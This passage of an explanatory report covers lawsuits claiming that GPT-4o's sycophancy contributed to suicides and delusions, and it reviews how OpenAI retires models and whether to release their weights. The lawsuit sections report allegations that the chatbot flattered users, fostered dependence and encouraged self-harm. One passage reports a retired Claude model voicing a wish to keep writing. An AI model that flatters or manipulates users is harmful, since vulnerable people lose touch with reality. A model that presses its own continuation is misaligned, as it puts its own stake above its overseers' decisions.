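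The first author founded Keido Labs, which makes and runs the scoring tool, EmpathyC. The paper discloses this, and also that OpenAI had no part in the study. Keido Labs benefits if its tool appears to reveal dangers that other tests miss, which is roughly what the paper argues. It has no obvious stake in which OpenAI model scores best, and the researchers had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy. The conflict of interest doesn't justify dismissing the results, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

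### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August that year. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into hopelessness when a person might have urged him to get help. They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to their complaint, the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but failed to block talk of self-harm.

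Seven more suits followed on 6 November. Four concern the suicides of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin filed the other three over delusions that they say ChatGPT caused. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs in all seven allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

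OpenAI's posts confirm only part of that allegation. By spring 2025 the company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, and some testers had sensed a problem with one update. The posts do not cover what staff said before the model's release in May 2024. The plaintiffs will need to produce any written warnings that exist from that time.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December, alleging, according to Fortune (2025), that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. In its online description of the plaintiffs' case, the law firm Hagens Berman names GPT-4o as the model and alleges that he spent hundreds of hours talking to it in the months before the killing. If so, most of those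 conversations cannot have involved the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months before he died.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the plaintiffs rely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers answer for dangerous goods. They argue two main theories:

- **Design defect.** ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous as OpenAI designed it. The plaintiffs point to its sycophancy, its humanlike manner, its memory of intimate details and its habit of prolonging conversations, which they say fostered psychological dependency.
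- **Failure to warn.** OpenAI knew of these dangers, or should have known, and did not tell users or the parents of minors.

Some of the families also argue that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against aiding suicide. Their cases are civil, and the families cite the alleged crime as evidence of negligence.

OpenAI's posts about sycophancy could help either side on the failure-to-warn claims. OpenAI could hardly deny that it knew by 2 May 2025 that a sycophantic model might endanger someone's mental health. It could answer that the posts told the public about this risk. The plaintiffs could reply that a post on a company website does not replace a warning in the app, where a person in crisis might have seen it.

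In another ChatGPT case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument may fit the Adams case better than the suicide cases, because Adams was a third party, whereas people like Adam Raine were users, and their families say the danger was plain in the conversations.

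### Where the cases stand

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated twelve California cases on 3 February 2026 as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). They include Raine, the seven November suits and the case First County Bank brought for the Adams estate. Coordination puts cases before one judge to avoid duplicated work and conflicting rulings, but does not make them a class action. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy paused the cases until a coordinating judge could take over, and did not decide whether any allegation was true.

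Press reports give other totals, with 13 cases in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) and 10 in Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). The higher figure may include a case that Murphy left out because he had no confirmation that the parties had received proper notice.

The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in the petition for coordination that all eight original cases involved GPT-4o. The four cases added later, and others filed since, may not all involve it. Plaintiffs kept filing new claims about GPT-4o after its retirement. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reported one in July from a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

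On 14 October, lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco, which they expect to join JCCP 5431. The same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent. But the states also complain about children's data, bad tax advice and autonomous agents, so their suits are much less specific to GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

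On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the Soelberg estate's federal case merely because of the related suit in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The San Francisco cases were still ongoing when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026.

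### What would count as proof of causation

A complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote. The quotations can still be important evidence because, if the logs are genuine, they show what ChatGPT wrote. A reply that encourages someone to die is a serious failure whatever happened next, but it does not by itself show that the person would have lived without it.

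California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the families need not prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. They would need the complete conversations, including any responses urging the person to seek help, and evidence about the person's health and circumstances beforehand. To connect the harm to GPT-4o's alleged defect, they would also have to identify which version produced the responses and show that a less sycophantic design would probably have led to a different outcome.

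Without a comparison, no number of individual tragedies can show whether GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If, for illustration, 10 in every 100,000 of them died by suicide each year, that would be 50,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A modest increase caused by GPT-4o could amount to a very large number of deaths and still be undetectable from a list of court cases.

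OpenAI is best placed to make the comparison. Its A/B tests give similar groups of users different versions of a model, and in August 2025 it moved free users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 at nearly the same time. It could check whether signs of crisis or delusion became less common in the same people's conversations after the switch, though other changes to ChatGPT would make the result harder to interpret. The plaintiffs may try to get such records through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other.

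## Ways to retire a model that people depend on

OpenAI has continued to retire models without waiting for the courts. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT a month after GPT-4o, and has since announced the end of GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. These retirements show how far OpenAI changed its practice after the #keep4o protests. Its other options ranged from giving longer notice to publishing the model, but they do not all help the same users.

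### Notice before and after GPT-4o

The table covers removals from ChatGPT only. Where a press report is the earliest evidence of an announcement, the days of notice are a minimum.

| Model | Announced | Removal date | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first removal) | no advance notice | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
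| GPT-5.1 | no date in the release notes | 11 March 2026 | unclear |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | by 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | at least 27 |
| GPT-5.6 | by 24 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | at least 29 |

OpenAI's first change was to let old and new models overlap. VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5* reported that paying subscribers would have three months to compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 after the new model launched. OpenAI also said this sunset period did not affect other legacy models, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*. GPT-4o's users could reasonably have found that reassuring, but eleven weeks later they got fifteen days' notice of the model's retirement.

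The later notices follow no obvious rule. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.5 and o3 on the same day and described both as older models with limited usage, yet it gave o3 three times as much notice. *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026) reported GPT-5.5's removal date about four weeks ahead. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) still complained in *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) that there was no buffer period, because OpenAI was withdrawing the model from every plan at once and offering no legacy option. The article described an outpouring of comments under OpenAI's farewell post, but Xinzhiyuan's own concern was mostly practical, since newer models do more reasoning per request and a forced move can therefore raise a customer's costs.

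Users were upset again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that users called the decision "painful" and that fans considered the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) also described protests on X. Neither report measures how many people objected. Users had some reason to be surprised, because as late as 21 November OpenAI stated in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that the rollout of GPT-6 "does not retire older selectable models". This was true of the GPT-6 rollout, but OpenAI announced GPT-5.6's retirement within days.

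ChatGPT users therefore now tend to get about a month's notice. OpenAI also respects users' explicit choice of model better than it did in August 2025, when conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. During the GPT-6 rollout, people who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. But notice periods have ranged from 15 to 93 days, so ChatGPT users do not seem to have a guaranteed minimum like the one OpenAI promises developers. OpenAI also still changes models without renaming them. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced one such change in August 2026.

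### Longer notice and temporary access

Longer notice mostly helps people with an instrumental dependency. Someone who has built prompts and routines around a model can run the same tasks on its successor and fix what breaks. Wu cites software research that recommends this approach for APIs, with timely warnings and information about alternatives. Testing ahead works only if the successor is already available. OpenAI moved conversations from GPT-5.1 to newer models including GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was added to ChatGPT six days before OpenAI retired GPT-5.1. Nobody could have spent months preparing for that replacement, even if OpenAI had announced the retirement date earlier.

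Advance notice gives people with a relational attachment to a model time to say goodbye and save old conversations, but they still lose the model.

Temporary legacy access keeps the old model available after a new one becomes the default. GPT-4o's paying users had about six months of it, which is long compared with the other cases in the table. But OpenAI did not name an end date until two weeks beforehand, so users could not plan around it. A fixed date announced in August 2025 would have been more useful to people who needed to rebuild their work. Whether it would have helped attached users is less clear, since another six months with a companion can also strengthen the bond.

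Both measures take computing capacity and staff time, because OpenAI has to keep another model running and monitor it. If the model is unsafe, the measures also expose people to it for longer.

### Why a snapshot did not preserve GPT-4o

Snapshots are the best remedy for instrumental dependency. A developer whose software relies on the exact way a model formats an answer can keep using the same version until its shutdown date. In principle, a snapshot could also preserve a companion's manner of speaking, but the GPT-4o snapshots did not do this for ChatGPT users.

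The newest GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024, so it lacks every change OpenAI later made to ChatGPT's version, and chatgpt-4o-latest was never fixed to one version.

The other reason is that ChatGPT's replies depend on the system prompt, memories of the user and the earlier conversation, as well as the model. OpenAI's first remedy for the sycophantic update, for instance, was to change the system prompt. Someone who calls a snapshot through the API gets only the model unless they rebuild the rest, so even a snapshot from the right month might have felt unfamiliar.

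Keeping a better-timed snapshot available would cost OpenAI as much as serving any other model. The snapshot would also keep that version's faults, because correcting them would create a different version. And it would only delay users' loss of the model, as with the January 2027 shutdown of the remaining GPT-4o snapshots.

### Making the successor familiar

A cheaper approach is to make the new model feel more like the old one. OpenAI called its new everyday model "warmer" in *GPT-5.1* (2025) and said users had made clear that AI should be enjoyable to talk to. PhoneArena's *OpenAI has learned from its mistakes* lists eight tones users could choose, including Friendly, Candid, Quirky and Cynical. OpenAI was also testing controls for warmth and emoji frequency, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 to all ChatGPT users* (2025).

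These controls can help someone whose work depends on tone, such as a novelist or a person drafting customer emails. One user in Lai's collection complained about GPT-5's tone and did not care how clever it was, since "a lot of smart people are assholes". The controls probably help less with attachment, because the user who had lost Rui missed one particular character, and "Friendly" is a setting that millions of people can select. The controls cost OpenAI little, but a warmth setting needs careful testing because users who turn it up may also get more flattery.

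Exported memories and conversations preserve the personal context that a style setting leaves out. They help with instrumental dependency because people can carry over project notes, preferences and examples of good answers. They also make it easier to switch to another company, and Wu cites research suggesting that customers who cannot take their data with them have less bargaining power.

For attached users, the value of an export of old messages depends on what they think their companion is. Lai describes a study by Banks of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, in which some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. Others felt that the companion was bound to the app and grieved as if it had died. An export would help users who want to recreate their companion elsewhere, but it would not console those who are grieving. For them, keeping the old conversations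 in ChatGPT could even be worse than ending them, because a different model now replies in them.

Letting users export their chat histories is also cheap, but it creates a privacy risk. Years of personal conversations are sensitive, often mention other people, and may end up with a small company that protects them badly.

### Preserving the weights

A company can stop offering a model and still keep its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. This doesn't immediately help people with either kind of dependence, because they still can't use the model, but the company could bring it back later. Storing the weights costs far less than running the model for the public, though the company has to protect them from theft and remain able to run them on newer equipment.

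*Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) found that retirement almost never means complete deletion. OpenAI may well still have every version of GPT-4o, but users have no promise that it will keep them.

According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses extensively inside the company. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, asks whether it has any wishes about future models, and records the answers.

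Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but continued to offer it to paying users. In its interview, the model produced an answer about wanting to keep writing, and Anthropic gave it a blog a few weeks later. The interviews and the blog do little for people who depended on a model for work or companionship. Continued access for subscribers does much more, but Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights does not include it.

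### The proposal to release GPT-4o's weights

On 7 October 2026 an X user called BlueBeba, a longtime supporter of #keep4o, proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive and adopt a general policy on archiving retired models. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data, training methods or internal tools, and compared the request to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. BlueBeba argued that OpenAI would no longer have to serve the model, and accused the company of retiring GPT-4o as obsolete while considering it valuable enough to lock away forever.

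Campaigners had made similar demands before. A petition of 2 February asked for the weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. At the end of July, opensource4o, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked for the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, which also permits commercial use. Choosing that version would solve the snapshot problem. If OpenAI was not ready to decide, the coalition wanted at least a public promise not to delete the model. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded as of 11 October.

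Far fewer people seem to support this demand than support ordinary access. By that date the February petition had 472 signatures, while an older one to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930. The older petition had been open since April 2025, which explains some of the gap. But Wu found the same pattern in posts up to March 2026, of which 976 contained requests for long-term preservation or independent use and 11,613 contained requests for access.

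Releasing the weights could permanently help with both kinds of dependence, because no company could then change the model or take it away. Users would still have to rebuild its memories of them and would need powerful hardware or a business willing to host it. Rivals could study the model and, under Apache 2.0, sell access to it.

The larger drawback is that OpenAI could never take the weights back. Anyone can copy a downloaded file, and OpenAI would have no way to find and delete every copy. It was able to undo the April 2025 update within days because ChatGPT ran on its own servers. With released weights, it could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it. ChatGPT's parental controls and its routing of distressed users would not apply to private copies. People could also train a copy further to weaken its refusals or make it more flattering. A licence might forbid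 that, but someone would have to discover the violation and enforce the terms.

The coalition argues that release would be safe because OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behaviour. Those ratings are relevant to terrorism or hacking, but they provide little evidence about whether the model encourages delusions or dependence, which is what the lawsuits are about.

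### The dispute over continued access

Lai and Wu both think companies should give more weight to what users lose when a model changes. Lai argues that the process of changing models, and especially whether users keep some control over it, can matter as much as the quality of the new technology. Wu distinguishes replacing one version with another from replacing what people got out of it. A new model can be better on average and still worse for a particular group.

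Wu therefore proposes that companies disclose major changes, help people move established uses to the successor, and offer preservation or continued use when ordinary service ends. Users would also have a formal way to report likely effects before the company decides. Wu points out that individual subscribers, unlike large organisations, usually can't protect themselves by contract. The proposals are sensible, but Wu acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work.

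Roon, the OpenAI employee who had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", took the opposite view. An aligned model reliably behaves as its developers intend and in people's interests. The post, since deleted, was one employee's opinion and gave no supporting argument. Wu confirmed that Roon works at OpenAI from the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 document that lists Roon as a member of the company's technical staff.

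Roon's position still has a serious argument behind it. If people love a model partly because it flatters them, their devotion is poor evidence that it is good for them. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so it was deliberately removing some of what its most attached users may have wanted Wu's transition arrangements to preserve. The conflict is much smaller for people who used GPT-4o for work, since better notice and stable formatting don't require a model that fosters reliance.

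The campaigners reply that adults should make this decision for themselves. One user quoted by Lai compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a plate and claims to know what the child wants. Adults do make riskier choices than talking to a chatbot, and many of these users were paying for access. But the argument does not cover teenagers like Adam Raine or third parties like Suzanne Adams, and it is weaker for someone who is losing touch with reality.

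The argument that adults should be free to choose the model therefore supports optional access on OpenAI's servers better than it supports releasing the weights. On its servers, OpenAI could check ages, warn users about the model's known faults and intervene in a crisis. It would probably intervene by routing the conversation to another model, which campaigners were also protesting.
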